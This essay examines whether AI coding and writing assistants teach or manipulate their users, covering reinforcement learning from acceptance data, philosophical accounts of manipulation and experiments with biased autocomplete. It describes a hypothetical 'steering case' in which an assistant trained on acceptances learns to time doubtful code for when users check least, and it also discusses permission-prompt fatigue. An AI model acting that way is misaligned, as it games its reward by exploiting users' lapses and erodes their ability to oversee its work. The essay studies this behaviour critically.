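# Teaching versus Manipulation When an AI Assistant Changes How Its Users Work

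## How an assistant changes the way people work

AI assistants for writing and programming are built on large language models. They suggest text, code or actions, which the user can accept, edit or reject. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Over months of use, people tend to pick up phrases and coding habits that recur in an assistant's output, reorganise their tasks around it, and accept more of its suggestions with less checking. Some of this resembles what a good teacher does for a pupil, but some may be closer to manipulation. Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and it is usually thought wrong, though philosophers dispute its exact definition.

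People can easily miss such changes in their own work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of logs from 800 programmers, half of whom had become steady users of an assistant inside their code editor and half of whom had never used it. On average, users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, while non-users typed 75 more. Monthly deletions rose by an average of 102 among users and 7.6 among non-users. Users also switched back to the editor from other windows more often over time, while non-users did so less. Yet in a survey of 62 programmers who worked with AI, half saw no change in how often they edited their code, and 53% saw none in how often they switched context. This comparison does not prove that the assistant caused the difference in the logs, since people who take up a new tool may differ from their colleagues in other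 ways, and the survey was separate from the log study. Still, the findings are a reason not to rely too heavily on people's own accounts of how their work has changed.

### How suggestions reach the user

Code editors often show suggestions as ghost text, which is grey code that appears at the cursor when the programmer pauses. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in Copilot, the assistant sold by the code-hosting company GitHub. The software turns part of the programmer's file into a prompt, sends it to a language model and displays the continuation. The programmer can accept it by pressing a key such as Tab, and typing on counts as a rejection. A later kind, which GitHub calls next edit suggestions, predicts the programmer's next change anywhere in the file, such as a fix or some tidying up, and she can accept, reject or hide it.

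Writing tools work in much the same way. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, give the example of someone who types "how a" in a message, sees "how are you?" and accepts it with one keystroke. The assistant in *From Use to Oversight* (2026), an experiment on how people supervise AI writing tools, instead displays up to five candidate passages, and the writer inserts one or ignores them all and keeps writing.

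Besides proposing text, an agent edits files, runs commands and connects to the network. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode asks for the user's permission before most such actions, so its suggestions are proposed actions. Manual mode was the default until 14 August 2026, when auto mode replaced it for most individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as risky. Users can still choose manual mode, and they still approve or reject the plans an agent draws up before a larger job.

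### How responses become training data

Copilot logs the time, the prompt, the suggestion and whether the suggestion was shown, accepted or rejected. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed log from a large technology company. For each of 66,329 suggestions, that log also records how long the suggestion took to appear, how much of it the programmer accepted and what she changed afterwards.

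These records depend on how acceptance and rejection are defined. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a set-up that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if she has only turned away to answer a colleague. Programmers also don't keep all the AI code they accept. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a finding that they later delete about 18% of it and heavily rewrite another 7%.

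Companies can use records of how users respond to train the model further. One way is reinforcement learning, which scores what a model does and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how this works in the code editor Cursor. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. The average score for showing a suggestion is therefore positive only when the user's chance of accepting it is above 25%. Cursor then releases the adjusted model, collects users' responses and repeats the process, with each round taking 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

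Edits carry more information than a yes or a no. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, take the case of a user who asks for an email, receives a draft and changes it before use. A developer can do three things with that pair of texts:

- train the model to produce the edited version directly;
- treat the pair as a comparison in which the user preferred her own version to the draft;
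- count the changes and treat the total as a cost, which training then tries to reduce.

A draft that the user leaves unedited scores zero on the cost measure, the best possible result. Misra and colleagues argue that edits should be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in solving their own problem. This argument is plausible for the changes people make but weaker for the changes they do not make, because a draft sent unread scores the same as a perfect one.

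The signals for agents are broader. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training loop that can produce a new version of Cursor's coding agent every five hours. The reported measures include whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user's next message is a complaint. Data of this kind now comes from ordinary customers as well as from staff and volunteers. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train its models on the interactions of individual Copilot subscribers who had not opted out, but not on those of business customers. The training data includes "outputs accepted or modified by you".

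So the influence runs in both directions: suggestions affect what users do, and what users do affects later suggestions.

### Knowledge, wants and checking

An assistant can change what a user knows. For example, a programmer may learn about a library function from a suggestion and remember it. The assistant can also change what she wants, so that she comes to prefer short functions to long ones, or a brisker tone in her emails. And it can change whether she reads each line it writes, skims, or accepts anything that looks roughly right.

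A user's knowledge and checking habits can change independently. A programmer who learns a lot from an assistant may check its work more strictly because she now knows which mistakes to look for, while another may learn nothing and stop checking. Checking does not always decline with use. One regular user interviewed by Sergeyuk and colleagues reported triple-checking anything AI had written and still feeling uneasy about it. Knowledge and wants are harder to separate, since a person who comes to prefer a new style usually believes something new about its merits.

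### When accepting unread pays

Less checking is not always a mistake, and a little arithmetic shows when it makes sense. Suppose that a right suggestion, accepted unread, saves B minutes compared with writing the code by hand, and that a wrong one loses L minutes, most of them spent finding and undoing the error. If p is the chance that the suggestion is right, accepting it unread gains pB − (1 − p)L minutes on average. This is more than zero when

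p > L / (B + L).

If B = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 9/10. One wrong suggestion accepted unread cancels the time saved on nine right ones, so she should accept a suggestion unread only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Now suppose her team installs automatic tests that catch most errors soon after they enter the code. A wrong suggestion then loses her only 3 minutes, and the threshold falls to 3/4. She can now accept a suggestion with an 80% chance of being right without reading it, which she shouldn't have done before the tests. An observer would see her checking less, and she would have a good reason for it.

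The rule compares accepting a suggestion unread with ignoring it, but reading it first is often better than either. Suppose half a minute of reading would expose any error. At L = 9, accepting unread is then better than reading only when p is above about 0.94, because below that the expected loss of 9(1 − p) minutes exceeds the half minute spent reading. The rule's threshold is therefore the minimum p for accepting a suggestion unread, and the p required is higher when reading is an option.

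Designers of assistants use similar calculations. Mozannar and colleagues derive the minimum chance of acceptance at which a tool should display a suggestion. They divide the time needed to wait for the suggestion and verify it by the time that accepting and editing it would save over writing the code after a rejection. If reading takes 10 seconds, writing 60 and editing 20, the tool should show the suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 10/40, or 25%. Cursor's example has the same form as the programmer's own rule, with B replaced by 0.75 and L by 0.25. But p in both calculations is the chance that the user will accept the suggestion, whereas p in her rule is the chance that it is right. These probabilities stay close as long as she checks well, but can diverge when she does not.

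The user also never sees the true probability p that a suggestion is right. She has only an impression of it, and she accepts a suggestion without further checking when that impression reaches her acceptance threshold. She will accept more suggestions if they come to seem more likely to be right or if her threshold drops, and either change can happen with or without good grounds.

### One programmer, four explanations

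Consider a programmer whose acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that she accepts, rises from 40% to 50% over a few months. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports a much larger rise at one company, from 4.7% to 38.0% in six months, and treats it as a sign of sustained code quality. A rate can also rise without any change in the user. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that hiding the 53% of suggestions that Copilot users were most likely to reject would raise acceptance from 22.5% to about 45.6%, a figure they expect to be too high. To rule out that effect, suppose this programmer sees about as many suggestions as before. She might have come to accept more of them in at least four ways.

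In the idiom case, she has learned a better way of writing code. She used to build lists with a loop of four or five lines, and the assistant kept proposing a one-line form. At first she rejected it as unfamiliar. Then she worked out how it behaved, tried it and found her code easier to read. She would now write it that way even without the assistant. She still checks its suggestions as carefully as before, but more of them are what she wants.

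In the earned-trust case, her taste has stayed the same and the assistant has become more reliable. She kept reading its suggestions closely for some weeks after an update, found fewer errors, and saw fewer of her tests fail. Her estimate of p rose because p had actually risen, and she could show a sceptical colleague the evidence.

In the fatigue case, an assistant prompts a user constantly. Its suggestions are no better than before, and a wrong one does as much harm as ever, but she has answered so many that she now accepts some just to clear the screen. Nobody intended this. This is a familiar worry with agents that ask permission. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that reviewers catch fewer problems after seeing many of them.

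The steering case is a hypothetical about what training could produce, and it does not describe any existing product. Suppose that training has rewarded the assistant for accepted suggestions, and that over many rounds it has come to offer them when and how she checks least. Doubtful code might tend to arrive late in the afternoon, straight after a run of easy and correct completions, or in blocks too long to read comfortably. Her acceptance rate rises because she checks these suggestions less carefully.

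A manager looking at the acceptance rate would see the same ten-point rise in every case. Fuller logs would help, but only partly. Jiang and colleagues found that a programmer's past acceptance ratio was among the best predictors of whether she would accept the next suggestion, but settled taste, well-founded confidence and reflex would all produce that pattern. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers go back over 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing at each moment, such as verifying the code or thinking about something else. A statistical model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time with those labels and 62% without them, so ordinary logs evidently omit much of what determines whether a programmer accepts a suggestion.

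Asking users why they accept an assistant's suggestions has limits. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a study of AI writing suggestions, people who accepted a suggestion often gave only vague approval as their reason, while those who rejected one could usually name a specific fault. Users' behaviour might be more informative. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each step more often than newcomers do, but also interrupt it more often. They may be checking less, or they may be checking where it is more useful.

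We can't tell which of the four changes are objectionable from a higher acceptance rate or from less checking. The acceptance rate rises in all four, and the programmer whose team installed automatic tests checks less with good reason.

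## What manipulation is

When people call an influence manipulative, they usually mean both that it is a certain kind of influence and that this kind is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats these as separate questions. The identification question is how to tell manipulative influences from others, and the evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong and why. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) similarly separates what the word means from what moral status manipulation has.

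The philosopher Allen Wood argues against merging the two questions by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder is wrongful homicide. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) illustrates his point with social media. If someone asks what is wrong with these platforms, the answer that they can be manipulative is informative if "manipulative" picks out influences with features one could look for. If the word only means "wrongful", the answer repeats the complaint. The same applies to a complaint about a programming assistant.

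Keeping the questions apart also allows for justified manipulation. Wood's example is a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. More hold that it is wrong unless something cancels or outweighs the wrong. The rules of a game can cancel the wrong, so misdirection on a football pitch isn't wrong at all. In the interrogator's case, the lives at stake outweigh it, though it would still have been better to find the bomb by honest means if he could.

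Philosophers also disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. Harm can't be the whole explanation, because people object to manipulation even when it leaves them better off. Claudia Mills points to the manipulator's attitude, since he doesn't care whether the reasons he gives are good as long as they work. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Many others think it is wrong because it undermines autonomy, although *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous.

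### Between persuasion and coercion

Suppose a manager wants a programmer to start using an AI assistant. He could show her how much time it has saved her colleagues, which is rational persuasion because it gives her reasons she can examine. Threatening to dismiss her would be coercion, because it would leave her no reasonable alternative. He could also do something in between, such as exaggerating the savings, making her feel guilty for holding up the team, or raising the subject every morning until she gives in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten such tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including charm, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement.

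The middle ground between persuasion and coercion also contains harmless influences. People dress up for interviews, although their clothes are poor evidence of how they would work. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking can put people off without telling them anything new. Few people would call either manipulative. A designer who makes Tab the key for accepting suggestions also influences programmers without persuading or threatening them. If all such influence were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, argument would be the only acceptable way to influence anyone. A useful definition therefore has to cover only part of this middle ground.

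A person can also manipulate others by changing their situation rather than their minds. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, report that they talked him down, and suggest admitting him overnight. The police had a false belief about Smith, and Noggle calls his influence on them psychological manipulation. The officer knew what Smith was up to but no longer had a workable way to refuse, which Noggle calls situational manipulation. A coding agent could also change a user's situation, for example by rewriting forty files before asking for approval, which makes it hard to refuse whatever the user thinks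 of the code. But the four cases of the programmer mainly concern her state of mind, as do most of the definitions that philosophers have proposed.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Several definitions contain words such as "deliberately", which would exclude the fatigue case and perhaps the steering case. We assume for now that an influence can be manipulative even if nobody intended it, so that we can compare the definitions' other differences.

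### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in that person's decision-making. An influence is covert in their sense if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so.

Framing is a good example. More patients seem to agree to an operation when a surgeon describes it by its 90% survival rate than by its 10% death rate, though the two figures mean the same thing. A surgeon who picks the first wording to get a yes has told the truth and made no threat, yet the patient doesn't know that the wording affected her. Framing also comes up in the debate over nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented.

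The main counterexamples are tactics that everyone can see. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone does so openly, and guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open. Some philosophers have proposed that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but the teenager doesn't hide his intention either. Defenders of the account can reply that parents who know what is going on and give in have made their own decision, even if for a poor reason. This reply keeps the definition consistent, but it excludes several tactics that most people would readily call manipulative.

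Applying the account to an AI assistant is difficult because users can see only part of its influence. A programmer can see the text of a suggestion, but not why it appeared. If the tool follows a display rule like the one Mozannar and colleagues derived, she can't see its prediction of whether she will accept a suggestion, or the suggestions it withheld. She may also not notice how months of suggestions change her habits, even though she saw each one.

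An unseen cause isn't enough to make an influence manipulative, or all assistants and most textbooks would be manipulative. Even in the idiom case, the programmer doesn't know why the assistant kept proposing the one-line form, which may be common in the model's training data. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a narrower criterion: manipulation works only because the person is unaware of how it works. So we can ask whether the assistant's influence would still work if the programmer knew how it worked.

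In the idiom case, she would keep using the one-line form because she has tried it and found her code easier to read. In the earned-trust case, she would agree that the update changed her habits and point to her test results. In the steering case, if she learned that doubtful code tends to arrive late in the afternoon, she would start reading carefully at that hour. That influence depends on her ignorance, so it counts as hidden. The fatigue case is less clear. She can see the prompts and may know that she has stopped reading them, but knowing this doesn't make her less tired. On Strudler's criterion, her fatigue is the result of a hidden influence only to the extent that she hasn't noticed it.

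### Experiments with biased writing assistants

Researchers have tested whether visible suggestions can influence people without their noticing. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI assistant biased for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these participants were twice as likely as people writing without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say that they held the same opinion.

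*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants wrote about social issues while an assistant offered biased completions. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Both the participants' texts and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026.

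The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports that participants' opinions shifted by roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about an eighth of its range. It also reports that participants moved towards the assistant's view even when they did not accept its text. If so, measuring how often writers accept suggestions can miss this kind of influence entirely.

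Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people prewritten arguments. The information in the suggestions therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. The researchers' explanation is that users end up writing the biased view themselves, and psychologists have found that writing in favour of a view can change the writer's attitude.

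Warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift, whether they came before or after the writing. The hidden-influence account doesn't easily explain this, because if the suggestions worked only because people didn't know about the bias, a warning should have weakened their effect. The warning may have been too general. Someone can know that an assistant may be biased without noticing which sentence is affecting her, so the influence is still hidden. But the influence may also not depend on ignorance, and may persist even if she understands it fully. Most participants missed the bias, which fits the first explanation better but doesn't rule out the second.

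Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in an interview with Science News, which is a fair description on the hidden-influence account. The experiments show that people can see every word of a suggestion and still not notice its effect on them, but they are a limited guide to the programmer's situation. The researchers deliberately built in the bias, the tasks were about opinions rather than code, and a survey after one writing task can't show how long the shift lasts. The experiments also measured what people believed, not how carefully they checked.

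### Willingness to disclose

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, offers a related rule of thumb that influence is suspect if the model would not willingly disclose how it is influencing someone. This rule applies the idea of hidden influence from the influencer's side, and it is practical because the influencer can use it before acting and without first defining manipulation.

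The rule gives plausible results in three of the four cases. A developer could happily tell programmers that its assistant recommends a shorter way to build lists, or that a new version makes fewer errors. The developer would not want to tell them that the assistant waits until they are tired to suggest doubtful code.

But people also keep quiet about harmless things. Friends conceal a surprise party, and a company may hide how it ranks suggestions so that competitors can't copy it. The rule therefore treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of manipulation.

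Willingness to disclose is even weaker evidence that an influence is benign. The nagging teenager hides nothing. Emotional blackmail works only if the target knows about it. A man who will end a friendship unless he gets his way has to make that clear. A company can also be open about the fatigue case by saying that its agent asks permission before most actions and that users approve nearly every request. Anthropic has said both about Claude Code's manual mode. Disclosing this helps customers and researchers, but it doesn't help a tired user read the next prompt.

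The rule also assumes that the influencer knows what it is doing. In the steering case, training might have produced the timing without giving the assistant the ability to report it. The assistant would then show no reluctance to disclose the timing, and its developers might not know about it either. They would have to look for the pattern in the data, for instance by checking whether errors cluster when users read least.

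An influence can keep working after a person learns about it, either because she agrees with it on reflection or because she can't resist it. A stricter test that accepts any influence that would survive such disclosure would therefore accept too much. Good teaching would pass, since a pupil who learns why her teacher chose an example can still learn from it. But nagging would pass too, and the biased suggestions kept working after warnings.

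### Pressure

In a 1986 book on informed consent in medicine, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King developed another account of manipulation, in which open pressure is central. In one of their examples, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has neither persuaded him nor left him without a choice. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases as manipulation, which they place between persuasion and coercion in how much control it exerts.

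This account explains why nagging and emotional blackmail seem manipulative, but it leaves out trickery. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as Othello's friend and ruins him by feeding him false suspicions, without pressuring him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. The account also needs a way to exclude ordinary pressure, such as a reasonable deadline. Rudinow proposes that pressure is manipulative only when it plays on a weakness that the person applying it believes will make the target unable to resist.

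The fatigue case fits the pressure account best of the four. Every prompt interrupts the programmer's work and takes effort to read, and she can dismiss it by saying yes. It is less clear whether the case fits Rudinow's narrower version. A nagging teenager relies on his parents getting tired, but tiredness defeats the purpose of permission prompts, which is to make people check.

The steering case involves much less pressure. A block of code that is too long to read comfortably may put a little pressure on the programmer, but a doubtful line after several easy ones puts none. The pressure account and the hidden-influence account disagree about both cases, because the programmer can see the pressure in the fatigue case but can't see, and hardly feels, the influence in the steering case.

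### Trickery

A manipulator can trick someone by lying to her, making her angry at the wrong person, or drawing her attention away from what matters. In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle proposed that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. He defined manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of these ideals. Anne Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the person's own interest. For Mills, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

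Iago is the standard example. He gives Othello false beliefs, unfounded suspicions and a jealousy that his wife's behaviour does not justify. The steering case is similar, on a small scale. After ten easy and correct completions, the programmer overestimates the chance that the eleventh is right and gives it too little attention. The order of the suggestions misleads her, even though each one may be an honest attempt at code.

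Supporters of this account disagree about whose standards count. Noggle (1996) and Mills say that the influencer must regard the belief or reason as bad. Others, including Jason Hanna, say that it must actually be bad. Consider a company that believes standardised tests are harmful and builds a writing assistant that favours this view. The company has tricked nobody by its own standards, but under the objective standard we may have to know whether the tests are harmful before we can decide whether it has. Under the hidden-influence account we don't need to know this, because the assistant is manipulative if users don't notice what it is doing.

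Nagging and peer pressure are also counterexamples to the trickery account. A teenager who smokes so that his friends won't make fun of him may be right that they otherwise would. Similarly, the tired programmer may have no false beliefs about the suggestions she accepts, and may know that she hasn't read them. Michael Cholbi argues that wearing down people's resistance can lead them to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. If such intentions count as faulty, the trickery account covers the programmer's case, although "trickery" is no longer a good name for it.

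### Reasons and mistakes

Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The programmer's main reason for accepting a suggestion is the chance, p, that it is right. In the earned-trust case, her acceptance rate rose because p rose, and it would fall again if the errors came back. In the steering case, the assistant has found that she accepts more at five o'clock than at ten, although its suggestions are no more likely to be right at five.

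Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons rather than disabling it. In the steering case, the programmer reasons sensibly that an assistant which has just been right ten times will probably be right again, and the order of the suggestions takes advantage of that reasoning. On Renzo's view, someone can also manipulate a person into doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Some of the code she accepts at five o'clock will be fine, but its quality is not why she accepts it. A company therefore couldn't rebut the charge of manipulation just by showing that most of the accepted code worked.

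The difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is deciding which reasons matter. In the idiom case, the one-line form is easier for the programmer to read, but a colleague who maintains the code may find it harder. The assistant has then helped her respond to her own reasons and perhaps ignore her team's. In the fatigue case, she has reasons both to read the next prompt and to save her energy. Gorin's definition gives no clear answer until we decide how much each reason counts.

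Noggle now defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. He defends this theory in a 2025 book and discusses it again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). Trickery works by giving the person a false belief or another faulty state of mind. Pressure works by leading her to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. The parent who buys the phone to end the nagging, for example, knows that he shouldn't.

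This account covers the steering case and, if we continue to ignore intent, the fatigue case as well. With the earlier figures, a right suggestion saves one minute and a wrong one loses nine. If the programmer accepts code unread when it has an 80% chance of being right, she loses a minute on average:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

If she knows the odds are bad and accepts the code to clear the screen, she makes the mistake of acting against her own judgement. If she has stopped thinking about the odds, her mistake is inattention.

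The theory is weak where it claims that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia, because giving in can be sensible. If a man will sulk for a week unless his wife cancels an evening out, she may reasonably decide that the evening isn't worth it. She has made no obvious mistake, yet he still seems to have manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another doubt, about why manipulation is wrong. People often experience manipulation as a violation, and the badness of making a mistake may not explain that.

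### A concept without a strict definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a strict definition. In his 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation. What unites the cases is a metaphor, that of operating a person as if she were a machine, and an influence can fit this metaphor more or less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that he thinks matter:

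- the influencer intends to operate the person in this way;
- the influence works by getting into her head;
- it exploits her psychological vulnerabilities;
- it is not transparent;
- it has effects on her that she doesn't want;
- it differs from what people would expect in the situation.

The steering case has most of these features, though obviously not intent, so it is close to a clear example of manipulation. The fatigue case is further from one. It has unwanted effects and involves a psychological vulnerability, but the prompts are visible and users expect them. The idiom and earned-trust cases have hardly any of the features.

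None of the accounts gives much reason to call the idiom or earned-trust case manipulative, provided that the programmer really did test the new form and really did see the errors fall. They differ over the other two cases, even with the question of intent set aside:

| Account | Fatigue case | Steering case |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, unless she fails to notice the change | Yes |
| Pressure | Yes on a broad version | Mostly no |
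| Trickery | Only if worn-down intentions count as faulty | Yes |
| Failure to track reasons | Depends on which reasons count | Yes |
| Induced mistake | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen's cluster of features | Some resemblance | Strong resemblance |

Cohen's approach fits this pattern well, but it makes the word "manipulation" less useful as a criticism. He counts many harmless acts as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Jongepier and Klenk draw the related conclusion that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, there can't be one moral reason that counts against all of them.

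Barnhill argues that, for many purposes, a more useful approach is to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation, and then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. In the steering case, the feature is that the assistant's timing takes advantage of poor checking without the programmer's knowledge. In the fatigue case, it is that there are more prompts than a person can read carefully. These problems need different remedies. Fewer prompts would help the tired programmer but might do nothing about an assistant that had learned when to offer doubtful code.

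### A definition for measurement

To measure harmful manipulation, the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately getting around or weakening their capacity to reason, whether by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. This definition combines elements of the trickery and reasons accounts.

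Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm to the process of deciding from harm in the outcome. They hold that manipulation always harms the process, even if it fails or happens to help. Harm in the outcome occurs only if the person changes her beliefs or behaviour to her own disadvantage. They note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

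The researchers measured the process by looking for eight cues in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an outside group, attempts to make the user doubt her surroundings, attempts to make her doubt her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They measured outcomes by recording changes in people's beliefs and asking for small commitments, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues, some talked to a model with a covert goal but no such instructions, and the rest read one-sided information cards.

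Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only on public policy, where 30.3% of replies contained at least one when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other, even though the instructed version's replies contained cues more than three times as often. Results varied by topic. In the finance studies, for example, the instructed version was better at strengthening beliefs that participants already leaned towards. The researchers conclude that evaluators should measure how often a model uses cues separately from how well it changes minds.

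The eight cues also leave a gap for programming assistants, because they are all things a model might say in conversation. The assistant in the steering case offers ordinary code, without guilt, threats or false promises, and influences the programmer through when the code appears and how much of it there is. An evaluator who only counted the cues would rate it as free of manipulation. To detect its influence, the evaluator would have to record how likely each suggestion was to be right, when it appeared and whether the programmer read it.

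## Teaching, habit and nudging

Another way to judge an assistant's influence is to compare it with teaching, which nearly everyone approves of. Teachers change what their pupils know, want and do, sometimes for life, and we rarely call this manipulation. If an assistant changes a programmer the way a good teacher would, that counts strongly in its favour. But people also pick up beliefs and habits through indoctrination, conditioning and repetition, and from the outside the results can look like learning.

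### Reasons the pupil can judge

In *Reason and Teaching*, the American philosopher Israel Scheffler (1973) put critical thought and independent judgement at the centre of education. On his account, a teacher must do more than get someone to believe or do something. She must, at some points at least, submit her reasons to the pupil's own judgement. The pupil may ask why, and she owes him an answer that he could find inadequate. For example, she teaches geometry in Scheffler's sense when she shows a class the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and lets them look for a gap in it. Making them recite the result would not be enough, even though the result is true.

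Conditioning changes behaviour through reward or relief, whatever the person believes. In the fatigue case, a programmer says yes to a prompt and it goes away. After enough repetitions the relief alone may keep her saying yes.

Indoctrination leaves a person unable or unwilling to question the beliefs it instils. Philosophers disagree about whether its defining feature is the content, the method, the intention or the closed mind that results. R. M. Hare thought it was the intention. In his view, an adult who trains a child without giving reasons is indoctrinating her only if he is trying to stop her from learning to think for herself. Suppose an assistant offers one style of code so consistently that a programmer can no longer imagine another. This might count as indoctrination if we judge only by the result, but not on Hare's view, because nobody was trying to close her mind.

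Ghost text suggests a line of code without giving reasons, so the programmer has to judge it herself. She can read it, run it, compare it with what she would have written and, if the assistant has a chat window, ask for an explanation. An assistant can therefore meet Scheffler's condition, but mostly when the user takes the initiative. The explanation also has to be correct, because a fluent but false one wouldn't help her judge the code.

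### Habits that come before reasons

Scheffler's condition can't apply to every moment of learning, because children learn to tell the truth and take turns before they can follow an argument for doing so. In *Reason and Habit* (1974), the British philosopher R. S. Peters asked how a child gets into "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021) takes this phrase as his starting point in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke’s Second Perfection*.

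Reasoning well depends on habits, such as looking for evidence and hearing the other side. Nobody can argue a child into these habits, because a child without them wouldn't respond to the argument. If forming habits in people without giving them reasons were always objectionable, teaching children to reason would be objectionable too.

Harðarson says this is not a logical paradox, but he thinks it is a dilemma for anyone who follows Aristotle. Aristotle held that people become able to follow reason through habituation, but he didn't explain in detail how habituation leads to autonomy. Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, replies that the supposed paradox rests on a misreading of Aristotle. On her view, forming a habit need not conflict with developing intelligence and reflection, and it is part of how people come to see situations correctly. A child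 who learns to share, for example, may also learn to notice who has been left out.

Programmers learn this way too. A beginner runs the tests before submitting her code because a senior colleague insists on it, and she sees the point months later, when a test catches a bad mistake. So an assistant's suggestion can be the start of real learning even without an explanation.

But "she will see the reasons later" could excuse any habit, including saying yes to every prompt. The claim is a prediction, and it is more likely to come true for some habits than for others. Each time the beginner runs the tests, she gets some evidence about her code and about whether tests are worth running. When she accepts a suggestion without reading it, she usually gets no evidence until something breaks.

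### Nudges and boosts

Behavioural scientists draw a related distinction in public policy between nudges and boosts. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also take little effort or money to avoid. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with boosts, which aim to improve people's competence to make their own choices.

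Their main example is a retirement savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree now to pay more into their pensions whenever they get a pay rise. The scheme works because people mind giving up future money less than present money and seldom leave a plan once they are in it. Employees don't have to understand either tendency for the scheme to work.

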